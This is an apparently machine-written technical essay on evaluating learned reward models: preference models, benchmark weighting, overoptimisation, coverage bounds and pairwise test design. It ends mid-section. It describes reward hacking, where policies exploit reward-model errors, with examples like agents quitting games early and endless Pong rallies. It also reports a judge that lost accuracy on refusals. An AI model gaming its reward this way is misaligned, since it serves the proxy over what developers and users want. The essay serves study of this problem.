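# Building test sets for learned reward models that cover the range of situations they may face

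## Learned reward models and the purpose of testing them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. The reward function takes a state (the circumstances the system is in) and an action, and returns the reward as a real number. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions, and training looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. In a board game, the reward function is easy to write, since it can return one for a win and zero otherwise.

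Few tasks outside games come with such a rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, such as camera pixels and joint angles, and it is far from clear which function would identify a well-scrambled egg. Designers can write an approximate reward, but a policy may then score highly without doing the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards, and others that collected intermediate rewards and never reached the goal.

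People can often recognise the behaviour they want even when they cannot define or demonstrate it. But having a person score every action would be impractical, because training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Designers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a neural network to them, and use the network's predictions as rewards. This network, called a reward model, is a proxy for the true reward, which is whatever the designers actually want maximised. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

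Language models fit the same scheme. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and appending that token as the transition. Every part of the problem is known except the reward. A program can check the answer to some mathematics problems or run test cases on code, but no such program exists for a summary or a piece of advice, so the reward has to come from data.

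Kaufmann and colleagues point out that training in two stages, first the reward model and then the policy, lets designers evaluate the reward model in isolation. Designers can then look for its mistakes before any policy has learned from them.

### What the labelled data look like

In control problems, such as robotics and video games, the usual unit is a short trajectory, a sequence of observations and actions. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. People could also call the clips equally good, or decline to compare them, which excluded the pair from the data. A typical answer took three to five seconds. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, the team trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function.

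Where a true reward function exists, as in most games, researchers can label data with numbers instead of comparisons. They record the true reward of each transition (one step from a state, through an action, to the next state) or the total over a clip, and fit the reward model to those numbers. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons worked much better than scores on continuous robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

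For language models, each comparison consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the paper describing a widely cited test set for reward models, explains that the labels may come from people, a program that checks the answer, or another language model. Both responses answer the same prompt, whereas in control tasks two robot clips generally begin in different states, so a person comparing the clips has to consider the robot's circumstances as well as its behavior.

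### The Bradley-Terry model

A label records which of two items won. A reward model outputs a score for each item. The standard bridge between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If items A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, then exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(0.5) is about 1.65, so the predicted probability that A is preferred to B is 7.39 / 9.04, or about 82%. In control tasks, r_A is the sum of the predicted rewards over all steps of the clip.

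Training adjusts the network to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)). In the example, the penalty is about 0.20 if the labeller chose A and 1.70 if the labeller chose B, so it is much larger for a confident mistake than for a confident correct prediction.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the probability at 82%. A single score therefore means nothing by itself, and if the data only compares responses to the same prompt, it doesn't determine how scores for different prompts relate. This is one reason tests mostly measure whether the model ranks items correctly, and seldom whether a score is right.

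The formula also allows for labellers who disagree or make mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the difference in true reward by a noise scale β before applying the formula. With β = 1, a difference of 1.5 gives the 82% above, while with β = 3 it gives 62%. Christiano and colleagues added a flat 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people make some errors even in obvious cases. Even the true reward would therefore not match some of the labels in a test set.

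### Scalar models and language-model judges

Learned reward models come in two designs. A scalar reward model, also called a discriminative one, is a language model with an altered last layer. It takes the prompt and response together as input, and a linear projection turns its final internal representation into one number (*RRC*, 2026). A generative reward model, or judge, writes a verdict or a grade, often after reasoning about the response in text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) also classifies models as generative if their reward is the probability they assign to a token such as "yes".

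In 2026 the leading developers are moving towards judges but have not settled on them. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5 and Kimi-K3 among the large models trained with generative rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek went furthest. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it replaced scalar reward models with a judge for tasks that are hard to verify, and kept rule-based checks for the easy ones. The judge follows written rubrics and is the same network as the policy, so both improve together in training. This complicates testing, because a judge tested at the start of training will have changed by the end.

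Others mix the designs. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a combination of rules, outcome reward models (which score a finished response) and judges. Its rationale is that outcome models vary less from one run to the next than judges do, but are easier for a policy to exploit. Scalar models also take less compute, because a judge needs a full run of a large language model for each reward. They remain common in research, and Aouad and colleagues used them throughout their experiments. When RewardBench 2 appeared in 2025, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters led its table with 84.1, ahead of Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 79.5 as a judge.

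Models are also used as judges in control tasks. *Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to examine the frames of a robot's attempt, reason about them in light of the instruction, and give each step a reward. All these systems count as reward models here because each substitutes for a true reward that nobody can query on demand.

### Two uses, one tendency

The simpler use is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system keeps the highest-scoring response.

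Reinforcement learning changes the policy. Zhao and colleagues describe three stages in a training step. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The cycle then repeats with the new policy. A judge that only compares responses can also provide the training signal. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) sampled two stories from the current policy for each prompt and had the judge compare them in both orders. They discarded pairs for which the two verdicts cancelled each other out, and trained the policy towards the winner in the remaining pairs.

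Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both select for the outputs that the reward model scores highest. Best-of-n picks the top-scoring of n samples from the original policy, so it can only return something that policy would already write occasionally. Reinforcement learning changes the policy gradually, and it can move further from the original because each update builds on the last. Developers therefore usually limit how far the policy may drift from its starting point.

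A response may score highly because it is good or because the reward model overestimates it, and selecting for high scores selects for both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out a simple case in which the score equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better in true reward. Such noise slows improvement in the true reward but does not reverse it. The true reward can fall as the score rises only if the errors are worse than this, for instance if they are larger for some kinds of response than for others.

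### The terms of a test

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model scores the better item higher. A model that does this for 830 of 1,000 pairs has a pairwise accuracy of 83%.

A reward model's measured accuracy depends on the *test distribution*, which is how likely each situation is to be included in the test set. A situation is one input the model may have to score, such as a transition or a prompt with its response. If nine in ten test prompts are casual chat, the accuracy mostly measures how well the model scores casual chat.

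A *distribution shift* is a change in the situations a model faces. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, the agent playing the tennis-like game Pong sometimes reached situations the labels didn't cover and learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. Language leaves even more room for such shifts, because a vocabulary of V tokens allows V to the power H possible texts of length H. Pan and colleagues observe that a policy in training therefore keeps reaching text unlike anything in the reward model's data.

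*Overoptimisation* begins when, during training, the predicted reward keeps rising but the true reward levels off or falls. For example, a summariser is overoptimised if its scores keep rising while readers find its summaries worse and worse. Gao and colleagues reproduced this pattern using a large reward model in place of human labellers.

*Policy regret* is the true reward lost by optimising the reward model instead of the true reward. Suppose a policy draws 100 responses to a prompt, each with a different whole-number true reward from 1 to 100. The reward model scores 99 of them correctly but gives the worst one a score of 101. It misorders 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so its pairwise accuracy is 98%. Yet best-of-100 sampling on these responses returns the worst one, for a regret of 99 points, the maximum possible.

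The example is contrived, but the asymmetry behind it is general. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a bound on the regret of anyone who picks the option with the highest proxy score:

regret ≤ (best true reward − highest proxy score) + largest overestimate of any option.

Here the first term is 100 − 101 = −1 and the second is 101 − 1 = 100, so they sum to 99, which equals the regret. Underestimates do little harm as long as one good option keeps a roughly accurate score, but a single large overestimate can ruin the choice if the policy can produce the overrated response. If that response turns up once in a million draws, best-of-16 sampling will almost never find it, whereas a long run of reinforcement learning may find it and then produce it every time.

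### Two questions a test may answer

How often a reward model is right on a given set of cases is a separate question from whether a policy trained on it will behave well. For years, the field's benchmarks more or less encouraged people to treat an answer to the first as an answer to the second.

Reward models that score higher on a test set can produce worse policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top models of the time, a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with worse results after reinforcement learning. Raychev and colleagues found a similar reversal in creative writing. They compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer at once, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons,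 the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak quality.

The two kinds of judge also differed in how the researchers trained them, so reasoning itself may not explain that result. The researchers measured quality using the ratings of a fixed 32-billion-parameter judge. That judge agreed with the votes of Reddit readers on 79% of held-out story pairs, but its agreement with people on the policies' later output is unknown. A follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, the experiment shows that the judge that is more accurate on fixed cases is not necessarily the better one to train on.

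The second question is harder. The situations that matter are the ones the finished policy will produce, and that policy does not exist when the test is written, so choosing which situations to include is itself a problem. Some errors also do more harm than others, as the 98% example shows, but an accuracy figure counts them all equally. The answer even depends on factors outside the reward model. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark closely tracked the results of best-of-n sampling, but that in reinforcement learning a high-scoring reward model could do markedly worse if its base model came from a different lineage than the policy. Training a policy and measuring its true reward answers the question directly, but requires a training run and a new set of labels for every candidate reward model.

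## Why one combined score can mislead

A combined score is an average over classes of situations, and every average has weights. Benchmark makers have to pick those weights before they know who will use the score, or for what. When two reward models are good at different things, the choice of weights can decide which one scores higher.

### Two ways to average the same results

The six domains of RewardBench 2 are factuality, mathematics, safety, precise instruction following (such as "Answer without the letter u"), Focus and Ties. Focus tests whether the model prefers an answer that stays on the question. Ties consists of questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Malik and colleagues compute the final score as the unweighted mean of the six domain scores, so each domain counts for a sixth, even though Focus has 495 prompts and Ties has 102. Pooling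 all 1,865 prompts would give Focus more than a quarter of the weight and Ties about a twentieth.

The table shows both methods applied to two entries from the first edition of the results (June 2025). One is a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model from Google, used here as a judge. The other is QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which its developers trained specifically to give rewards.

| Domain | Prompts | Share of prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
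|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 25.5% | 65.7 | 78.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 8.6% | 55.3 | 37.2 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 9.8% | 81.1 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 450 | 24.1% | 90.9 | 95.8 |
| Focus | 495 | 26.5% | 86.7 | 95.4 |
| Ties | 102 | 5.5% | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| **Mean, domains weighted equally** | | | **77.2** | **76.7** |
| **Mean, weighted by prompts** | | | **78.9** | **83.0** |

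With equal weights, Gemini's six scores add up to 463.1 and QRM's to 460.0. Dividing by six gives 77.2 and 76.7. To weight by prompts, multiply each score by the number of prompts in its domain, add up the products and divide by 1,865. For Gemini this is

(475 × 65.7 + 160 × 55.3 + 183 × 81.1 + 450 × 90.9 + 495 × 86.7 + 102 × 83.4) / 1,865 = 147,225 / 1,865 = 78.9.

The same sum for QRM is 154,851 / 1,865 = 83.0. Gemini led by half a point before and now trails by four points. The order changes because QRM is better in the three domains with the most prompts, while Gemini is far better at instruction following and mathematics, which have few.

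In five of the six domains, a model scores a point if it rates the one correct response above three incorrect ones. The Ties score also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap among the right answers, so the pooled figure is not strictly a share of prompts. Leaving Ties out changes little. Gemini then leads by 75.9 to 75.4 with equal weights and trails by 78.7 to 83.0 when weighted by prompts.

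The choice of weights also changes the ranking of newer entries. *VERA* (2026), a paper on retraining judges, reprints scores for several models that were released later in 2025 or retested. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Claude Opus 4 79.5 to 76.5 with equal weights, but trails it 80.4 to 81.1 when scores are weighted by number of prompts.

Weighting domains equally makes sense if prompt counts reflect how hard the prompts were to collect, while weighting by prompt count makes sense if the counts reflect how much each domain matters. Neither combined score shows how often a particular policy will face each kind of situation.

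The original RewardBench used yet another scheme. According to its documentation on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site that hosts the leaderboard, it weighted scores by number of prompts within each section and then averaged the sections, with two exceptions. Six sets of programming problems outnumbered the mathematics problems by 984 to 447, so it gave mathematics extra weight to make the two count equally. It also halved the weight of a section built from older test sets, so that developers would gain less by training on the public data that came with those sets. Each decision has a sensible reason, but averaging the sections means that the 1,431 reasoning prompts, nearly half of the benchmark's main set, count for as much as the 358 easy chat prompts.

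### Differences that an average conceals

The choice of weights can change which of two models ranks higher only when each model beats the other in some domain. Claude Opus 4 beat GPT-4o in all six domains of RewardBench 2, so it ranks higher under any weighting. One strong model less often beats another in every domain, because developers train for different purposes.

In an extreme example, *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compares a judge that follows learned rubrics with Skywork, a scalar reward model. Averaged over three benchmarks, the judge scores 87.2 and Skywork 90.3. Within RewardBench 2, however, the judge scores 81.9 to Skywork's 64.1 on precise instruction following, and 72.4 to Skywork's 96.7 on safety. On a test of only these two domains, the judge would win if more than about 58% of the prompts were about instruction following. A developer training a policy to fill in forms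 should probably not pick the same model as one training a policy to talk to teenagers.

An average can also hide changes in a single model. *VERA* retrained a 14-billion-parameter judge in rounds, using signals inside the network to find verdicts likely to be wrong. The judge's mean score on RewardBench 2 went from 67.06 to 67.35. Its scores rose by 2 to 10 points in five domains, but its accuracy in the sixth, safety, fell from 81.1% to 57.3%.

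The five gains add up to about 25 points and the loss is about 24, so the mean barely moves. A developer watching only the mean would have concluded that the retraining did no harm. The score weighted by prompts would have fallen by 0.8 points, which is also easy to overlook. But the team found that the retrained judges had become worse at recognising when a refusal is the right response, possibly because the retraining had shown them so many difficult ties.

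The damage was fairly easy to repair. After 24 training steps on 900 selected pairs, accuracy on a held-out part of the safety prompts rose from 54.0% to 78.6%, though the judge's agreement with human votes on another test set dropped by 2 points. But someone had to look at the safety score separately to see that the judge needed repair.

In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on both versions of RewardBench, similarly advises users to evaluate models on the dimensions that matter most to them and not rely on "a narrow one-size-fits-all score".

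### When training changes the mix

So far the classes of situations have stayed the same and only the weights have changed. A developer who knows exactly which questions users ask could choose the weights to match. The combined score could still mislead, because training a policy changes which answers the reward model has to score.

In an invented example, a company wants to train an assistant to answer questions from a pharmacy's customers. It has two candidate reward models, A and B, and tests them on pairs of answers from three classes. Before training, 90% of the assistant's answers are plain, 8% state a dose and 2% cite a source.

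| Class of situations | Share before training | Share after training | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 90% | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| Answers stating a dose | 8% | 25% | 60% | 88% |
| Answers citing a source | 2% | 15% | 50% | 85% |
| **Overall, before training** | | | **91.3%** | **89.7%** |
| **Overall, after training** | | | **79.5%** | **88.8%** |

The overall accuracy is the accuracy in each class multiplied by the share of that class, added up. Before training,

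A: 0.90 × 95 + 0.08 × 60 + 0.02 × 50 = 91.3

B: 0.90 × 90 + 0.08 × 88 + 0.02 × 85 = 89.7.

Model A wins, even though it does no better than a coin toss on answers that cite a source. If training then moves the mix to 60, 25 and 15%, the sums become

A: 0.60 × 95 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.15 × 50 = 79.5

B: 0.60 × 90 + 0.25 × 88 + 0.15 × 85 = 88.8.

A much smaller shift in the mix is enough for B to overtake A. If answers stating a dose always outnumber answers citing a source by four to one, B moves ahead once the two classes together make up about 14.5% of answers, up from 10% at the start.

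The error that makes A unreliable on answers with doses could also lead training to produce more of them. Suppose the better answers in A's training data often stated a dose, so A learned to give a higher score for any dose, right or wrong. That would explain why its scores don't reliably separate correct doses from incorrect ones. A would also score answers with doses above plain answers, so a policy trained on A would learn to state doses more often.

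A could also make the opposite error and mark down every answer that gives a dose. The assistant would then learn to avoid doses, so customers would get fewer wrong doses but also miss some right ones. A's 60% accuracy is compatible with either error, because pairwise accuracy within a class doesn't measure how the model scores that class against others.

The example is simpler than reality. A policy trained on A would drift in a different direction from one trained on B, so there would be two mixes after training instead of one. Accuracy within each class would probably change too, because the assistant would start to write kinds of dose answers that were not in the test. Reweighting the old accuracies accounts only for changes in how common each known class is.

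### Preference Proxy Evaluations

If a policy exploits whatever its reward model judges badly, the reward model's score on its weakest class should predict the policy's quality better than its average score does. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* tested this in 2024 with a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Frick, Li and colleagues count 12 metrics and 12 domains in their announcement, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, but the data fall into two parts.

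The first part consists of human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The team sampled 50,000 of these comparisons, removed duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, and then drew 16,038 pairs. The votes came from 6,120 people, and the answers from 20 models in more than 121 languages. For each reward model, the team measured how often it agreed with the voters, excluding ties. It also measured whether the reward model's combined choices ranked the 20 language models in the same order as the votes did.

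The second part uses automatic checks instead of votes. Its prompts come from five established tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Four language models answered each of their sampled prompts 32 times, and a program marked every answer right or wrong. The team removed prompts that a model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, which left 2,555 prompts with 81,760 answers.

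With 32 answers to the same prompt, evaluators can simulate best-of-n sampling and see whether the chosen answers get better as n grows. On the coding problems, many reward models showed overoptimisation.

Both parts of PPE avoid a weakness its team saw in earlier benchmarks, where researchers often made the worse answer by deliberately damaging a good one. Language models made the errors in PPE on their own, so they are closer to the errors a reward model has to score in training.

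The votes also provide an example of a misleading combined score. The team included a naive baseline that favours longer answers. It agreed with the voters on 59.8% of pairs, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models that the team later used for training. On the pairs in which voters preferred the shorter answer, it agreed with them 6.1% of the time.

#### Nine reward models, nine policies

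To find out which measurements mattered, the team trained nine copies of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. The original model first wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all of them. For each prompt, the reward model's highest-scoring answer became the "chosen" answer, and one picked at random from the lower ranks became the "rejected" answer. The team then trained each copy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a language model more likely to write the chosen answers and less likely to write the rejected ones.

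The team ran the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, together with three unaltered Llama models. Visitors cast 12,190 votes, and the team used the Bradley-Terry model to compute a score for each policy from them. The table shows those scores next to each reward model's accuracy on the earlier votes. The middle column gives each reward model's lowest accuracy across six categories: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, mathematics and pairs of similar answers.

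| Reward model | Accuracy, all votes | Lowest of six categories | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 65.8% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62.9% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60.8% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 58.6% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 59.3% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 60.7% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 55.8% | 1173 |
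| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 59.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 57.7% | 1172 |

The original Llama model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models failed to improve it, including Nemotron, which is by far the largest at 340 billion parameters. Each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the bottom four are effectively tied with each other and with the original.

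Plain accuracy on the human votes was the best single predictor of these scores. How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models had a correlation near zero with them. Mathematics was the most informative of the automatically checked tests.

The team then compared ways of combining the categories. They rescaled the results so that each category had the same mean and spread, then took different quantiles of each reward model's category scores. Quantile 0 is the model's lowest category score, 0.5 its median and 1 its highest. For nearly every metric, lower quantiles predicted the Arena scores better than higher ones. With accuracy as the metric, a low quantile gave the highest correlation, 0.80. The team's explanation is that a reward model has to be robust on all inputs, since the policy can exploit a weakness in any domain.

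#### How much weight the finding can bear

With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.29 to 0.96. In the published tables, the correlation is 0.71 for accuracy on all votes, with an interval from about 0.09 to 0.93, and 0.79 for the lowest accuracy without rescaling. Both correlations come from the same nine policies, so overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but one or two policies could easily produce a gap of 0.08. The team also tried several quantiles on several metrics, and the best of many attempts will usually look somewhat better than it is.

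The nine models are also not fully independent, since three developers account for two each. The two Athene models, which lead every column of the table, come from a group that included four of the benchmark's authors. Without those two, the correlation drops to 0.28 for accuracy on all votes and to 0.48 for the lowest category. The lowest category still correlates more strongly, which mildly supports the team's explanation, but with only seven models neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

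The result also depends on which categories are included. The team published accuracy on pairs in which voters preferred the shorter answer, but left them out of the quantile analysis. Adding this category to the other six changes the correlation for the lowest accuracy from 0.79 to about −0.27. InternLM2-7B was right on only 45.8% of these pairs but produced the third-best policy, while Nemotron, the most accurate on them, produced the worst.

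It makes sense to leave the group out because it is defined by how people voted, so a reward model that simply favors short answers will do well on it. Voters on Chatbot Arena also tend to prefer longer answers, so the final scores may not penalize a reward model that does the same. Still, anyone who plans to judge reward models by their worst class needs to decide what counts as a class before seeing the results. PPE has no safety category because the team removed potentially harmful conversations at the start, so a judge that has trouble with refusals, like the retrained one in *VERA*, could pass without anyone noticing the problem.

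Finally, the training was off-policy, meaning all the answers came from the original model rather than from the policy as it changed. A reward model could still pick an overrated answer out of 16, but the policy never had the chance to find new overrated answers and learn to repeat them, which is the most plausible way for a weak class to ruin a policy. Weak classes could therefore matter more in ordinary reinforcement learning than they did here. The team cautions that its results apply to this base model and this training method.

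I take the finding as a reason to look at the weakest classes, but I don't think it shows that the lowest score should replace the average.

 

### The case for averages

An average over many prompts is less noisy than the score for one class, and the lowest of several noisy class scores tends to be too low even when the model does equally well on every class. If models are ranked by their lowest class score, a reward model could lose to a worse one by chance because of a single small class.

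An average with the right weights can also be what a developer needs. Suppose a company uses a reward model to filter a fixed collection of answers and knows how many of them belong to each class. The weighted average then gives the share of comparisons the model will get right, and no policy is being trained on the model's mistakes. In the pharmacy example, A would be the better choice for sorting the assistant's existing answers if a mistake about a dose did no more harm than any other mistake. It presumably does more, so the weights should reflect how harmful errors are as well as how often they occur.

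Averages sometimes predict well in practice, too. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between mean RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-n results across 113 reward models. The interval around that correlation is narrow, from about 0.82 to 0.91, because it is based on far more models than the nine in PPE.

However, the predicted results were themselves an average over seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and general chat. None of the seven tested safety, so a reward model that could no longer recognise a proper refusal could still have picked good answers on all of them.

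## Deciding which situations the tests must cover

A test set has full coverage if it gives positive weight to every situation that any policy could reach. Nobody can meet this standard in a useful way for language models, but the mathematics behind it shows which gaps in a test set are dangerous and how dangerous they can get.

### The frequency-ratio bound

Write μ(s) for the share of the test distribution that falls on situation s, and π(s) for the share of the policy's situations that fall on s. Let e(s) be the reward model's error on s. It can be 0 or 1 for right or wrong, or the size of the mistake, but never negative. The average error in use is the sum of π(s)e(s) over all situations. Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(s) leaves the sum unchanged:

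Σ π(s) e(s) = Σ [π(s) / μ(s)] × μ(s) e(s).

Let C be the largest value of the ratio π(s)/μ(s). Putting C in place of every ratio can only make the sum larger, so

average error in use ≤ C × average error on the test distribution.

If the policy reaches a situation that has no test weight, C is infinite, and even a perfect test result guarantees nothing.

In the invented pharmacy assistant example again, answers that state a child's dose have 0.1% of the test weight, and the reward model misjudges all of these answers and no others. Its test error is therefore 0.1%. Training then leads the policy to write such answers 20% of the time. The ratio of their share in use to their share in the test is 0.20 / 0.001 = 200, so the error in use is 200 × 0.1% = 20%. A small test might not reveal the problem. A set of 1,000 cases drawn from the test distribution contains one such answer on average, and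 about 37% of sets that size contain none (0.999 to the power 1,000 is about 0.37).

The ratio can be far larger for pairwise accuracy. If the policy draws two responses independently, and each is now 200 times as frequent as in the test, the pair is 40,000 times as frequent.

The ratio comes from the theory of learning from fixed data. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) apply it to the preference data used to train language models. They say the data have global coverage when the ratio stays below a fixed number for every policy, and describe this as the strongest coverage condition in reinforcement learning.

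Using the reward model more cleverly doesn't remove the need for coverage. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) measures a reward model's error on responses from the original policy and proves lower bounds on regret that make coverage necessary. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) constructs a case where the pairwise error is small but the loss of true reward is large. The reward model gives the same top score to every response in a small region, so no selection method can tell them apart, and the true reward lies entirely in the part of the region that the method picks least. This is a worst case, since the construction needs unbounded rewards.

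The upper limit on C depends on how developers use the reward model. In best-of-n sampling, a response can be selected only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability under the original policy. So C is at most n if the test responses come from that policy and the test prompts match those in use. A test error rate of 0.1% then means an error rate of at most 1.6% under best-of-16.

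Reinforcement learning has no such cap. Developers usually penalise the policy's KL divergence from the original policy, which is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its original one. This average can stay low while the ratio for a few responses becomes huge. Song and colleagues calculate that the ratio can reach exp(ε/p), where ε is the limit on the divergence and p is how often the policy now writes the response. With a limit of 2 and a response that the policy writes 20% of the time, the ratio can reach exp(10), or about 22,000.

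### Why full coverage is out of reach

Sampling test responses from a language model formally covers every text, because the model gives every possible token some probability, but it can make C extremely large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token responses, so at least one has a probability of 10^-100 or less. For a policy that always writes that response, C is at least 10^100.

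A real test set also contains only a few thousand of these texts. Pan and colleagues point out that even a slight rewording counts as a new state, probably one the reward model has never seen, which may explain why scores can change considerably when only the wording changes.

Testers therefore have to group situations into classes and cover each class. The bound still works with C as the largest ratio of a class's share in use to its share in the test, provided each class has about the same error rate in both. Training will probably break that assumption, as in the earlier pharmacy example.

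Testers can also use the bound to decide how to divide the test weight among classes when they don't know which classes the trained policy will visit. The policy could end up spending all its time in the class with the least weight, so the worst possible C is 1 divided by that weight. Equal weights minimize this worst case, so with 49 classes, C is at most 49. Control problems sometimes allow finer choices. For example, EPIC, a distance between reward functions, lets the tester pick a coverage distribution over individual transitions.

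### Factors, levels and combinations

A systematic way to find classes of situations is to list the factors that vary between them and choose a few levels for each. For a language model, the factors would include topic, language, length of the conversation, stage of the task, tool output and user intent. Boundaries between levels are useful where the reward model's behavior is likely to change. For example, if its training data contained no conversation longer than 20 messages, "over 20 messages" should be a level of its own.

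Five factors with four levels each give 4^5 = 1,024 combinations. At 50 cases per combination, a full test would need 51,200 cases. Software testers have the same problem, and often settle for covering every pair of levels from different factors. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes an application that must run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser, network protocol, processor and database. Ten tests are enough to cover every pair of components of different types.

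For five factors with four levels each, 16 cases are enough to cover every pair of levels from different factors. This is the minimum, because any two factors have 16 pairs of levels between them and each case contains only one of those pairs. The table gives one such set for the pharmacy assistant.

| Topic | Language | Messages so far | Tool output | User's aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | English | 1 | None | Information |
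| Doses | Spanish | 2–5 | Outdated | Misuse |
| Doses | Arabic | 6–20 | Error | Reassurance |
| Doses | Hindi | Over 20 | Correct | Complaint |
| Side effects | English | 2–5 | Correct | Reassurance |
| Side effects | Spanish | 1 | Error | Complaint |
| Side effects | Arabic | Over 20 | Outdated | Information |
| Side effects | Hindi | 6–20 | None | Misuse |
| Interactions | English | 6–20 | Outdated | Complaint |
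| Interactions | Spanish | Over 20 | None | Reassurance |
| Interactions | Arabic | 1 | Correct | Misuse |
| Interactions | Hindi | 2–5 | Error | Information |
| Orders | English | Over 20 | Error | Misuse |
| Orders | Spanish | 6–20 | Correct | Information |
| Orders | Arabic | 2–5 | None | Complaint |
| Orders | Hindi | 1 | Outdated | Reassurance |

Any two columns contain all 16 pairs of their levels, each exactly once. Adding a sixth factor with four levels, such as the stage of the task, would require more than 16 rows.

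A more obvious method is to start from a default case and change one factor at a time. This also takes 16 cases here (1 + 5 × 3), but it covers only 7 of the 16 pairs for any two factors, because no case combines two non-default levels. That is sometimes enough. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* (Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues) cites a study of five programs with 128 planted faults in which this method found as many as sets that covered every pair.

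Pair coverage can miss errors that need three or more levels at once. The five factors have 640 combinations of three levels, and the table contains a quarter of them (160). The only Arabic question about doses comes with an error message from the tool, so a reward model that fails only when such a question is paired with an outdated record would pass all 16 cases.

How much this matters depends on how many factors usually combine to cause an error. In one NASA application, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, pairs brought the total to 93%, and triples to 98%. Other programs needed larger combinations, and NIST warns that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more. These figures come from conventional software, where a failure often depends on a few if-statements. A neural network has no such statements, so the figures are at best a reasonable starting guess for reward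 models.

Reward models also differ from software in that they may be right on one case and wrong on another with the same levels, so a single case per row would reveal very little. With 50 cases per row, the test has 800 cases, including 200 for each level and 50 for each pair of levels. Because every language occurs equally often with every topic, a difference in accuracy between languages can't come from a difference in topics. When accuracy is low on one row, testers can change its levels one at a time to find out which matter.

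### Where the situations come from

Each row of such a table is only a description, and someone still has to find or write cases that fit it.

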